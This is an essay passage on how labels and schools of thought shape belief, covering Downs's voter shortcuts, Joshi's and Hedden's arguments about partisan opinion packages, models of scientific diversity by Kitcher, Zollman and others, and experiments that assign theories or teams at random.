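*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs 1957) gave a classic defense of relying on labels, which the economist Anthony Downs developed in his book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. He started from the time and effort it takes to become informed. Suppose having the better party in office is worth $5,000 to a voter, and his vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the right party is then worth half a cent to him, which hardly justifies an evening spent comparing tax plans. Downs concluded that it is rational for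 most citizens to learn only what they pick up about politics without effort, by talking with friends or reading a newspaper at the barber's.

Such a voter can compare the parties' ideologies instead of their policies. Downs used "ideology" to mean a picture of the good society and of the main policies for creating it. Voters can treat ideologies as "samples of all the differentiating stands." This helps even with problems nobody has foreseen. A voter can't ask candidates about a banking crisis that hasn't happened yet, but he can guess that a socialist and a libertarian would handle it differently.

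Voting by ideology works as a shortcut only while parties act on their ideologies. Downs thought that voters would distrust a party that suddenly abandoned its ideology, and that they would eventually stop voting by ideology if it no longer predicted what parties did. That could take a long time, because people who use ideology to avoid following policy will find it hard to notice the change.

The convenience also has drawbacks for voters. In *Why representatives are ideologists though voters are not*, Glazer and Grofman explain how a candidate with a simple ideological label can defeat one whose positions don't fit any label, even if fully informed voters would prefer those positions. And since voters use ideologies to tell parties apart, they may hear little about what the parties agree on.

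Downs's argument covers decisions in which one person's effort makes almost no difference. An economist writing a paper on rent control is in a different situation, because her job is to examine the claim. So is someone deciding whether to give up meat, who will live with the result. Downs's voter is also trying to predict what a party will do, and he can do that well using an ideology that is entirely false.

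### When the shorthand misleads

A label misleads when the speaker and listener use it differently. In the United States "liberal" usually means left of center, while in the Netherlands it often suggests support for lower taxes and freer markets. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50% chance that a Dutch visitor wants a higher minimum wage, then raises his estimate to 85% when she says she's a liberal. If only 30% of self-described Dutch liberals want a higher minimum wage, his estimate has gone from 20 points too high to 55 points too high. Technical vocabularies of the kind Ryle complained about make such mistakes more likely. Labels can also mislead because many people choose ones that don't match their own policy views.

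Listeners also go wrong when they assume that a school's claims must be all true or all false. The label "Stoic" is a good guide to which claims people believe together, but some of those claims can be true while others are false. For example, a Stoic may find that imagining misfortunes in advance makes her calmer, which is some evidence for the Stoics' advice but none for their belief that nature is providential. An opponent makes the same mistake in reverse if he refutes the argument for providence and concludes that the exercises are useless.

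### Being right about everything

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi uses this gap to argue against political partisans in *What are the chances you're right about everything?* (2020). He lists nine claims that divide Americans, on subjects such as abortion, gun control, the minimum wage, carbon taxes and policing. Taking a position on one doesn't seem to commit anyone to a position on the others.

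Yet the opinions go together. In a survey of 406 people that Joshi cites, people's descriptions of their politics on a seven-point scale had correlations of 0.48 to 0.58 with their answers on each issue. The correlation between height and weight among male college students is about 0.4. The political label therefore accounted for between 23% and 33% of the variation in answers to each question (the square of the correlation). That makes it a useful shorthand, though a much rougher one than "utilitarian" was for Marcus.

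If one side is right about all nine claims, a person who takes the other side on every issue is wrong all nine times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine wrong. Joshi compares this to a hard physics quiz, where the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth and everyone else's would be scattered. Nobody would expect a second large group to agree on the wrong answers.

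A single mistake can cause consistent errors within one subject, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets one landing calculation after another wrong. But it's hard to think of one that would make people wrong about abortion, guns and wages alike. Low intelligence wouldn't, because poor reasoners should still be right about half the time. Distrust of experts might, but Joshi points out that conservatives, whom liberals accuse of such distrust, are often closer than liberals to economists' views on economic policy.

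Joshi finds one explanation more promising. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that conservatives respond more than liberals do to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives could be consistently wrong on the disputed issues if those responses distort moral judgment, but liberals could be if they reveal moral truths. A partisan would have to show which is the case. Joshi also suspects that Haidt's questionnaire exaggerates the difference, since it measures concern for sanctity partly by asking about chastity, and liberals may feel something similar about the environment.

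Joshi concludes that probably neither side has a monopoly on the truth, and that partisans should be less confident because they hold their packages of opinions largely due to influences like their friends and the news they follow. The argument doesn't apply to someone with a mixture of liberal and conservative opinions, though she may be irrational in some other way.

The calculation that gave Nadia's five utilitarian claims a 17% chance of all being true leads to a conclusion similar to Joshi's, although Joshi doesn't multiply probabilities. Ten independent claims have a 35% chance of all being true if each is 90% likely, and an 11% chance if each is 80% likely.

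| Confidence in each claim | Chance that all ten are true | Expected number of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |

The calculation applies to anyone with ten opinions, including people who agree with no school, so it gives nobody a reason to change sides. At 90% confidence in each claim, the full package is still nine times as likely to be true as the same package with one particular claim reversed, which has a 3.9% chance. A member can reasonably keep all ten opinions while expecting about one to be false, without knowing which.

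### Can the claims rise and fall together?

She might object that her claims aren't independent, because they all follow from one principle. Joshi accepts this defense for libertarians and Marxists, whose political views might plausibly do so, and exempts them from his argument.

How much a shared principle helps depends on how closely the claims follow from it. Suppose a member is 90% sure of her principle, and each of her ten claims follows from it only if some further fact holds. She is 95% sure of each of those facts, the facts are independent, and every claim is false if the principle is. The probability that all ten claims are true is then 0.9 × 0.95¹⁰, or 54%. She is about 86% sure of each claim, and if the ten claims were independent, there would be only a 21% chance that all were true. The shared principle therefore more than doubles her chance of being right about everything, but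 that chance is still only a little better than even.

The views grouped under American political labels follow much less closely from a single principle. Someone with a special concern for the worst off, which liberals might say is the source of all their views, could still take the conservative side on minimum wages and affirmative action. Economists disagree about whether minimum wages help the poorest workers, and some scholars argue that affirmative action harms the students it is meant to help.

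Conservatives might appeal to small government to connect their views, but many of them want to spend more on border security. *The Rational Partisan*, the philosopher Hedden's reply to Joshi, adds that banning abortion also requires a fairly big government. Religion could connect opinions on abortion and same-sex marriage, but it has little to do with carbon taxes. If a party needed five separate principles to cover all its positions, its members would still have to explain why their opponents were wrong about all five.

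Another possible defense is that the claims share a reliable source. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own party's sources because they infer that these are more likely to be right, rather than out of loyalty. Joshi grants that a person could reasonably defer to a party if she had good grounds for thinking it reliable.

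But even a reliable party may not be reliable enough to justify believing all its claims together. If a party is right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten claims is only 35%. To be 90% confident in all ten, a member would have to believe something much stronger, such as that there is a 90% chance her party never makes a mistake, which few people who follow politics could believe.

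Hedden accepts that the issues are unrelated and still defends the partisan. In his model, a large population answers a set of yes-or-no questions. Some people think for themselves and do somewhat better than chance on each question. Others choose an opinion leader at random and copy all of his answers. If there are ten questions and the independent thinkers get each one right 60% of the time, only about 0.6% of them will get all ten right. But no other set of answers will be as common among them, because each correct answer is more likely than the incorrect one. The independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the correct answers, and each leader's followers form another around his.

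Someone at the core of one of two clusters, who can't tell whether hers is the one around the truth, has about a 50% chance of being right about everything, far better than 0.6%, because her claims are now true or false together. But Hedden says that her confidence in each disputed claim should also go to about 50%, since the other cluster is just as likely to be the one around the truth.

To do better than that, she needs evidence about the issues themselves, such as studies of how minimum wages affect employment. She can also ask herself how she formed her opinions. If she copied them from a leader, she is in a follower cluster, and in a two-cluster version of the model she should be nearly certain that the other side is right.

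The model also gives her a reason to be wary of large parties. Out of a million independent thinkers, only about 6,000 would get all ten answers right, but a popular leader could easily have 100,000 followers. Hedden acknowledges that the cluster around the truth might be neither large nor prominent. The 50% figure therefore doesn't apply to a Democrat or a Republican who has reason to suspect that both parties consist mostly of followers.

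### The feeling of having understood

Marcus may feel that he understands Nadia as soon as he hears that she is a utilitarian, and that feeling may stop him from asking her anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests an explanation in *The Seductions of Clarity*. People can't investigate everything, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought about something enough. He suggests that they often use a feeling of clarity as their cue to stop, and keep thinking while they feel confused.

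Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font. Nguyen thinks a whole system of thought can become more believable in a similar way. People who understand a subject can sort new cases quickly, see how they are connected and explain them to others. A system that makes all this easy will make people feel that they understand, even if its explanations are false. Someone who designs such a system to win converts has an advantage over an honest theorist because he doesn't have to make it accurate.

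Nguyen gives the example of Rush Limbaugh, an American radio host who presented politics as a struggle against malevolent forces, including the liberal media. When journalists accused him of falsehoods, his listeners could treat the accusation as something he had correctly predicted. They could also explain it effortlessly, which made his whole picture of the world seem even clearer. Nguyen also quotes a flat-earth filmmaker who described this satisfaction, saying that life and the universe now felt "more manageable."

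Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. His main cases are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores, such as students' grade averages, but a school of thought with an answer to everything could work the same way. A Marxist who can explain any strike, election or novel by class interest may rarely feel confused enough to look for another explanation. If Nguyen is right, a school can make people less curious even if they don't care about belonging to it, because they stop inquiring when they believe they have finished.

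True theories can feel clear too. Natural selection explains many facts about animals, and biologists aren't deceived when they find it illuminating. Nguyen recommends treating ideas that seem too clear as a reason to investigate further, much as people have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste too good. This is sensible advice about what to investigate, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what to believe, because it would count against natural selection. The advice matters most in subjects where mistakes are hard to see. A bad moral theory can seem clear for centuries because its failures are harder to notice than a collapsed bridge.

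### Using a label without leaning on it

Someone who treats labels purely as shorthand can still find them useful. They can help her decide which of two hundred papers to open first, or put together a panel of speakers who will disagree. She can vote by party for an office she knows nothing about, or give a stranger at a conference a rough idea of her views by saying she's a utilitarian. In each case she or her listener is guessing about people, and can correct the guess later.

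Someone who uses a label only as shorthand can't accept or reject a claim because of the school it comes from, unless she knows how often that school has been right about similar questions. She also can't adopt her own school's answer to a question she has never examined and defend it as confidently as the answers she has worked out herself.

A label is also less useful once the conversation starts. After Nadia has told Marcus what she thinks about promises, he can't learn anything more about that opinion from the word "utilitarian". If she is one of the 10% who reject the usual view, he has no grounds for calling her inconsistent until he has heard her reasons.

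Joshi advises a member who notices that all her opinions match her side's to lower her confidence and read what the other side has read. If she has seen only studies that find harm from minimum wages, for example, she should look for studies that challenge them. He warns against switching four or five opinions just for the sake of balance, which he thinks is not much better than consulting tea leaves.

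## Models of inquiry: can committed schools help a field?

A researcher who follows Joshi's advice will often become less sure of her school's claims. That is probably good for her own judgment. But if everyone in her field did the same, they might all give up on a promising idea before anyone found out whether it was right.

The best defense of schools is that a member's loyalty can help her field even if it makes her slower to change her mind, because she keeps working on an idea that others would have dropped too soon. Ryle conceded part of this argument, and philosophers have since built mathematical models of it. The models show what would have to be true for schools to help a field, but they can't show that real schools do.

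### Ten chemists and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a group of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them, and they still have not found the structure.

They have gone wrong because extra workers on the same method help less and less. Kitcher supposes that *n* chemists using a method will find the answer with probability

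p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. He also assumes, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances can be added together. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.3, and *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.4 for building models.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance of finding the structure |
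|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48% |
| 9 | 1 | 57% |
| 7 | 3 | 68% |
| 5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0 | 10 | 38% |

The tenth chemist to use X-rays raises the group's chance of success by less than one percentage point, while the first to build models raises it by ten. The group does best when its chemists split evenly between the two methods, even though nobody thinks building models is the better one.

Dividing researchers among methods doesn't always help a field, because some methods achieve little until enough people are working on them. Kitcher finds that if getting the most out of one such method would take the whole workforce or more, everyone should use the better method. A small field may therefore make more progress without a dissenting school.

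Kitcher gives two examples of stubborn scientists. In the 1920s and 1930s, the geologist Alexander du Toit kept defending the theory that continents drift, although geophysicists seemed to have shown that the necessary forces were impossibly large. The chemist Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, after nearly all his colleagues had abandoned it. Du Toit was right and Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks both were useful to their fields. In either case, nobody at the time could be certain whether the stubborn scientist was right.

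### How a group can drop the better treatment

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out, and they may stop looking too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one that they already understand well. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who favor the new treatment try it, and the other two use the old one.

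The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both trials come out slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2/3. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Once all four researchers have seen both results, everyone's odds fall to 4/9 of what they were, and even the most optimistic is only 46% confident in the new treatment. All four use the old one from then on, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake, even though each has followed Bayes' rule perfectly.

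If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's trial, she would still have been 56% confident and would have run another trial. Stubbornness could have had the same effect. If loyalty had led her to treat each result as having a likelihood ratio of 4/5, she would have ended at 55% and carried on. If she had weighed both results fairly but started at 75%, she would have ended at 57% and also carried on. The group benefits equally from her bias and her strong prior belief.

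In 2010 Zollman published a more general version of the model, in which nobody knows the success rate of either treatment. It works like this:

1. Each researcher starts with a rough estimate for each treatment, as if she had already seen a handful of successes and failures.
2. She gives 1,000 patients the treatment that she currently thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
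4. She adds the new successes and failures to her tallies, and her new estimate for each treatment is its share of successes.
5. Everyone repeats this for up to 10,000 rounds.

One treatment works 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. The difference is so small that in trials giving each treatment to 1,000 patients, the worse one would work for more patients almost half the time.

How often a group settles on the worse treatment depends on who sees whose results. In Zollman's simulations of the earlier version, where the old treatment's success rate is known, groups of six did so in roughly 10% to 20% of runs, though the exact figures mean little because they depend on how different the treatments are. Groups in which each researcher saw only a few colleagues' results tended to choose the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. An unlucky trial misled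 fewer people, so somebody was more likely to keep testing the better treatment. The less connected groups also took much longer to agree.

Firm starting beliefs can help for the same reason. Suppose a researcher starts as if she had seen two successes in four patients, and then sees two successes in ten more. Her estimate falls from 50% to 29%. If she had started as if she had seen 200 successes in 400 patients, it would have fallen only to 49%. With the firmer belief, she would need more unlucky results before giving up on a treatment, so she would test it for longer.

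But the disagreement has to end. Zollman says the group needs "transient diversity," a variety of opinions that lasts long enough to protect good ideas and then gives way to agreement. He warns, in a passage quoted in the reference entry *transient diversity*, that limited communication and stubborn starting beliefs together "make the diversity too stable," and the group does worse than it would with either alone.

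Medical researchers once dropped a correct idea about stomach ulcers in much this way. By the early twentieth century, some suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but his stain showed the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then lost interest in bacteria for over twenty years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who revived the idea, won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

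One doctor who had not given up, John Lykoudis in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His persistence may have helped his patients, but it did little for medicine, because other researchers can't learn from a stubborn person's results unless they see them.

### How much bias is too much

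The stubborn researchers in Zollman's model give every result its full weight, so they are not biased. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026), by the philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor, describes a model in which researchers do treat evidence unfairly. It is a version of a model Gabriel and O'Connor published in 2024.

Each researcher works out how probable a colleague's result was, given what she already believes. She then accepts the result with probability

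λ^t

where λ is the probability she gave it and *t* is her intolerance. If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If she thought the result had a 10% chance of occurring, she accepts it 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25 and 32% of the time when *t* is 0.5. She always accepts her own results.

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups of three to eleven researchers for each combination of settings. Groups settled on the better treatment more often as their researchers' bias increased, up to the highest level tested (0.75). Researchers who already favored the better treatment were harder to discourage after a run of bad luck, so their groups kept testing both treatments longer.

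With bias, the groups were more accurate but took longer to agree. Without it, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds. At the highest level of bias, a few percent of groups still hadn't agreed after 30,000 rounds, when each researcher had treated 30 million patients. Agreeing "eventually" can therefore take a very long time in these models.

The benefit also depends on researchers never completely ignoring unwelcome results. In another version of the model, from 2024, they reject any result they find too improbable. Some groups then split permanently into two camps, and the researchers who favor the worse treatment dismiss the data that could correct them. Someone who watched two schools argue for twenty years would struggle to tell whether they were slowly converging or would never agree.

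The bias in the first version also makes researchers reject many reports that match their beliefs, because any exact number of successes in 1,000 patients is improbable, even the most likely one. When *t* is 0.5, a researcher who is certain that a treatment works half the time will accept a report of exactly 500 successes only about 16% of the time, and a report of 450 about 1% of the time. Some of the benefit may therefore come from researchers taking in less evidence overall, as in Zollman's thinly connected groups. But Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a version in which researchers consider only which treatment a report favors. That version mostly avoids this problem, and moderate bias still helped.

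Other biases can hurt a group. Gabriel and O'Connor cite a 2025 paper in which Gabriel found that the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they have heard repeatedly, makes a network less likely to reach true beliefs. This matters for schools because their members often hear the same claims from one another.

### Only on hard problems

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) tested how much Zollman's results depend on his choice of numbers. It compared groups arranged in a ring, in which each researcher hears only from two neighbors, with groups in which everyone shares results with everyone else. With six researchers and treatments that work 50% and 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was only about two percentage points. When the better treatment worked at least 53% of the time, the advantage practically disappeared.

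Large groups didn't need the help either. When 100 researchers shared everything, they chose the better treatment 99.1% of the time, even when the two treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. A ring of 100 always chose it, but took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the group that shared everything.

Limited communication therefore helps mainly with hard problems, where the options are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each trial is small. Bias also seems to help mainly with hard problems. Gabriel and O'Connor report that when the treatments differ by 2.5 percentage points, nearly every group chooses correctly without bias, so bias can improve the results very little.

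A field can't easily use this as advice, because it would need to know in advance how much better one theory is than the other, which is what its researchers are trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues add that restricting communication is never the best remedy in their models, because more researchers or larger trials can make a group just as accurate without slowing it down as much.

The mistakes that stubbornness prevents can also be small. In Zollman's standard case, a group that settles on the worse treatment has one fewer success per thousand patients. Such mistakes matter more when small, noisy trials hide a large difference between treatments, and more still for Kitcher's chemists, who may never find the structure if they all choose the wrong method.

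Rosenstock and colleagues do accept the more general point that temporary disagreement helps a group avoid rejecting good theories, which they found in all their models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, by Smaldino and colleagues, argues that many of the things that help teams, including thin networks and people's reluctance to change their behavior, work in this way. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a survey of the field, cites some experimental support from several laboratory studies, in which people searching for solutions together sometimes did better when they saw less of one another's work.

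### What a school adds to stubbornness

The simulated researchers in these models have no name for their side and can't feel insulted when someone criticizes it. The models therefore support labels only if labels make people stubborn to roughly the right degree and spread people across more theories than they would otherwise work on.

Labels could easily concentrate people in one school instead of spreading them out. Simulated researchers get their starting beliefs at random, so both treatments usually have some stubborn supporters. But real students often join their teacher's school. If nine out of ten economists in a country are Keynesians, loyalty will mostly protect Keynesian theories, which were in no danger of neglect. To study whether dominant schools hold back their rivals, economists have looked at what happens in a field when a leading scientist dies.

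Members of a school also tend to trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Zollman describes three quite different models in which people form communities with high trust inside and low trust toward other communities. All three predict polarization. A school may therefore make its members stubborn in a way that helps the field, but also create the distrust that makes disagreement permanent.

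In another defense of bias, which Gabriel and O'Connor summarize, the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that biased people develop good arguments for their own positions, and that the group can then compare the best case for each side. A trial works in roughly this way, but the method requires the two sides to listen to each other, or at least a jury that listens to both. Ryle complained that schools generally ignore the case against them.

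The models also assume that evidence about an idea stops arriving when people stop working on it. Zollman notes that his four researchers might have recovered from their mistake if they had been passive observers, because they could still have received information about the new treatment. But many of the facts that divide schools become available whatever anyone believes. Governments will publish unemployment figures during the next recession even if every economist has given up on Keynes. A field risks more by abandoning an idea when only believers would run the experiments needed to test it.

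Most people with labels aren't researchers. A libertarian accountant who refuses to change her mind about rent control doesn't keep a line of research going. She might conceivably help by voting for politicians who will try an unpopular policy, but otherwise her stubbornness has the drawbacks that critics of labels describe and none of the benefits in these models.

### Working on a theory without believing it

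Even when stubbornness helps a field, it usually harms the stubborn person. The researcher whose loyalty kept her at 55% when the evidence supported 46% was useful to her colleagues, but she was overconfident. If her own child had needed treatment that week, she would have chosen the one the evidence was against. Some of the harm falls on her patients too. The philosopher Uwe Peters defends research aimed at confirming a conclusion chosen in advance because it can make science as a whole more reliable, but he too accepts that it can do so while harming the individual's thinking.

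She could have avoided the downside by running another trial while admitting she was only 46% confident. Real researchers can work on a theory they doubt, but nobody can in the basic versions of Zollman's and of Gabriel and O'Connor's models, because everyone always uses the treatment they believe is better.

Kitcher considered this solution and thought it incomplete. He argued that a scientist who wants only to have true beliefs herself should work on the theory most likely to be true, because working on a false one will probably lead her to more falsehoods. She has reason to work on the less likely theory only if she also cares about what her field discovers. This seems too strict, because she can test a theory she doubts to learn whether she was right to doubt it.

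Kitcher's own model also gives scientists a selfish reason to switch to a less popular method. Suppose a prize goes to whoever finds the molecule's structure, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. When all ten chemists use X-rays, each has about a 5% chance of the prize. One who switches to building models has a 10% chance, because nobody else is using that method. Others follow until six use X-rays and four build models, at which point nobody can gain by switching. The group's chance of finding the structure is then within half a percentage point of the best possible, and no chemist needs to believe that building models is the better method.

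Ambition doesn't always work so well. If a method needs several people before it achieves anything, the first person to switch gains nothing, and the whole field may keep its current method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move all her staff to the new method at once. A school could do something similar by giving several people a reason to take up an unpopular method together. This would help the field, and members could coordinate this way without being overconfident.

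Researchers can also explore on purpose. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a 2015 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which people sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they did this often enough, groups that shared everything did better than thinly connected ones, so limiting communication no longer helped. But the individual who explores gives something up while the whole group benefits, and Zollman warns that people left to themselves may explore too little. A funding agency could pay a few researchers to work on the less popular theory.

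Ryle's point about motivation remains. A researcher may not spend ten years on a theory she considers 40% likely, even with a grant, but a true believer might. The models can't settle this, because the programmer decides how long each simulated researcher persists. A field may need some members who are more confident than the evidence allows, unless a prize, a salary or interest in the problem is enough to keep people working.

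## Experiments that assign a theory, a team or a label by chance

The simulated researchers in those models are stubborn because a programmer made them that way. Researchers can test whether a label makes real people stubborn by assigning labels at random.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether calling themselves Keynesians changes how people read a study of government spending. Keynesians and other economists may read it differently because they took different courses, read different journals and trust different authors. So she recruits 600 people who have never heard of Keynes, tosses a coin for each, and tells those who get heads that they are Keynesians. With that many people, the two groups will be nearly the same on average in what they believe, what they know, whom they trust and how much they enjoy an argument. If the groups then read the study differently by more than chance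 would explain, the cause must be the label or the way she assigned it.

Experimenters using this method can assign only labels that people will accept from a stranger within a few minutes. They have used an invented theory, a national team, a noun and a feeling of expertise.

### Niffites and Luppites

In *The SPOT Effect* (short for "spontaneous preference for own theories"), Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017) tested a very weak tie between a person and a theory. They told participants about a faraway planet with two alien species and a theory that one species preyed on the other. Some participants read that the theory was their own, and others that it belonged to someone called Alex.

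*Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a version in which the theory was that Niffites were the predators and Luppites their prey. Participants saw seven facts, one at a time, and after each they rated how likely the theory was to be true. The first few facts mildly supported it (for example, Niffites are bigger), and the last few counted strongly against it (for example, observers had seen Luppites eating dead Niffites).

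Participants had no reason to care about Niffites, and they all saw the same facts, but they thought the theory more likely to be true when it had been assigned to them as their own.

That result might mean only that people distrusted Alex, so Gregg and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing people's own theory with one that belonged to nobody in particular. People still favored their own. According to Jarrett, the bias also appeared when the species had other names, when people took part online or in a lecture room, and regardless of age and gender.

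The third experiment tested an explanation for the bias. Gregg and colleagues had predicted the bias by reasoning that people think well of themselves and a good theory is a true one, so people will think their own theories are true. If so, people who flatter themselves most should favor their own theory most. The researchers measured self-flattery in four ways, including narcissism and claims to recognize words that don't exist, and found no such link. The bias seems to be real, but their explanation of it may be wrong.

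It is also small. Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* quotes effect sizes from the paper of between *d* = 0.23 and *d* = 0.34, where

d = (average rating of owners − average rating of others) / standard deviation

and the standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If the ratings follow a bell curve, between 59% and 63% of the owners were more confident in the theory than the typical non-owner was. Without any bias the figure would be 50%. For comparison, men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimeters, so an effect of this size would make one group of men about 2 centimeters taller than another on average. Nobody would notice that by looking at two men, one from each group.

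### A head start or a thumb on the scale

Owning a theory could make someone more confident in it in two ways. She might start out more confident and then weigh every fact fairly, or she might start out as confident as everyone else and then discount the facts against it. Suppose three people read one fact that should double the odds that the theory is true, and then another that should divide those odds by eight.

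| Reader | Before any facts | After the welcome fact | After the unwelcome fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair reader | 50% | 67% | 20% |
| Owner with a head start, weighing fairly | 60% | 75% | 27% |
| Owner who only divides by four | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Both owners end up more confident than the fair reader, but only the one without a head start has misjudged any evidence. To tell them apart, a researcher has to track their odds as each fact arrives. The odds of the owner with a head start are always 1.5 times the fair reader's. The other owner's odds equal the fair reader's until the unwelcome fact arrives, and then they are twice as high. That ratio would keep growing with more unwelcome facts.

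Jarrett writes that people believed their own theory more stubbornly as the evidence against it mounted. That could describe either owner, since both are still more confident than the fair reader at the end.

A head start might even be reasonable. Someone who imagines that she has a theory may assume she had reasons for it, and may trust those imaginary reasons more than Alex's. Or she may just be playing the part she was given, since people usually defend their theories. Neither motive would be much like a Keynesian's loyalty to Keynes.

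The experiment also had no group of fellow believers in the Niffite theory whom a participant might disappoint, so identity-protective cognition can't explain the result. Participants were more like an economist who has thought of a theory herself than like someone who joins a school with thousands of members.

### Team Spain and Team Greece

The experiment that put Americans on a "Team Spain" or a "Team Greece" did involve groups. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) report it in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, which covers two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The Association for Psychological Science gives a figure of over 600 people, presumably for one of the two experiments.

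The researchers wanted to know whether people favor claims that flatter their own side to protect an identity or because the two sides know different things. Real Democrats and Republicans differ in both loyalty and knowledge, so it's hard to tell which is responsible.

According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants took a fake personality test that appeared to place them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the assignment was random. They then judged statements as true or false. Some favored Spain, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece," and others favored Greece.

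The researchers analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell true statements from false ones (her sensitivity) from how readily she accepts statements in general (her threshold). Here are some invented figures for a member of Team Spain, with a far bigger bias than anyone would expect from a quiz:

| Statements | True ones she accepts | False ones she accepts |
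|---|---|---|
| Favoring Spain | 80% | 50% |
| Favoring Greece | 50% | 20% |

Her sensitivity is the first percentage minus the second, after each is converted into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. This gives 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 for the statements favoring Spain and 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 for those favoring Greece, so she is equally good at telling true statements from false ones in both sets. But she needs less persuading to accept a statement that favors Spain, so she believes more false statements favoring Spain and rejects more true ones favoring Greece.

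Hubeny and his colleagues found that people had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their randomly assigned team than for accepting statements that didn't, although the two teams did not differ in prior knowledge.

This comes close to meeting the test that most studies of labels fail. The chance that a coin toss puts someone on Team Spain doesn't depend on how many Nobel Prizes Spain has won, so the assignment is no evidence about that number (its likelihood ratio is 1) and shouldn't change her beliefs about it. Yet the assignment affected which statements people accepted.

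It is less clear that being assigned a team changed what anyone believed. A football fan who hears that her team is the best in the league may agree without thinking about it. The political scientist Matthew Graham (2026) writes in *Partisan Expressive Responding* that two decades of research suggest the political beliefs people express in surveys are likewise more partisan than what they actually perceive. Someone on Team Spain had even less reason to be careful, since nobody she knew would hear her answers. She may also have guessed that the researchers expected her to favor Spain because they had assigned her to that team.

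The task also did not involve changing one's mind. Participants judged each statement from what they already knew or could guess, and a member of Team Spain who wrongly accepted the claim about Nobel Prizes might drop it as soon as she saw a list of winners. The experiment is good evidence that being on a team can affect what people accept when they are unsure. The Niffite experiments had no teams, but they are more relevant to whether being on one also makes people slower to give up a belief.

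### Being a voter and voting

Some psychologists have argued that the difference in grammar between "I am a Stoic" and "most of my views are close to the Stoics'" matters. As Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) summarize the idea in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, people judge a trait of their own to be stronger and more lasting when they describe it with a noun ("I am a basketball fan") than with a verb ("I watch basketball a lot"). Using a noun might therefore make something a person does part of who they are.

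In 2011 the psychologist Christopher Bryan and three colleagues reported that people were more likely to vote after answering questions about being "a voter" than after answering questions about voting. They gave people a ten-question survey shortly before an election. Half were asked questions with the noun, such as how important it was to them "to be a voter" in the election, and half were asked the same questions with the verb "to vote." The researchers then looked up who had voted.

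In California in 2008, 95.5% of the noun group voted, compared with 81.8% of the verb group. In New Jersey the next year, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%. The noun had apparently raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points. Gerber and colleagues point out that such a large effect would be remarkable, since a piece of nonpartisan mail raises turnout by about half a point, and live calls from volunteers, the most effective kind of phone call, raise it by 2.9 points.

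But the California experiment had only 88 participants. If the two groups were equal in size, 42 of 44 people voted in one and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people. Gerber and colleagues repeated the survey by telephone with more than 4,400 people before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee, and found no benefit from the noun. A shorter, ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either version of the survey.

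Three of the four original researchers objected that people care about being voters only in an important and closely fought election, which those primaries weren't. Gerber's group tried again in 2015 with three elections for governor and one for mayor of Houston, and again found no difference. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) replied that people who repeat an experiment can analyze it in so many ways that they can easily make a real effect seem absent. According to Replication Index's *Christopher J Bryan claims replicators p hack to get non significant results* (2019), which sides with the replicators, Bryan's group had reanalyzed Gerber's data and found a significant effect.

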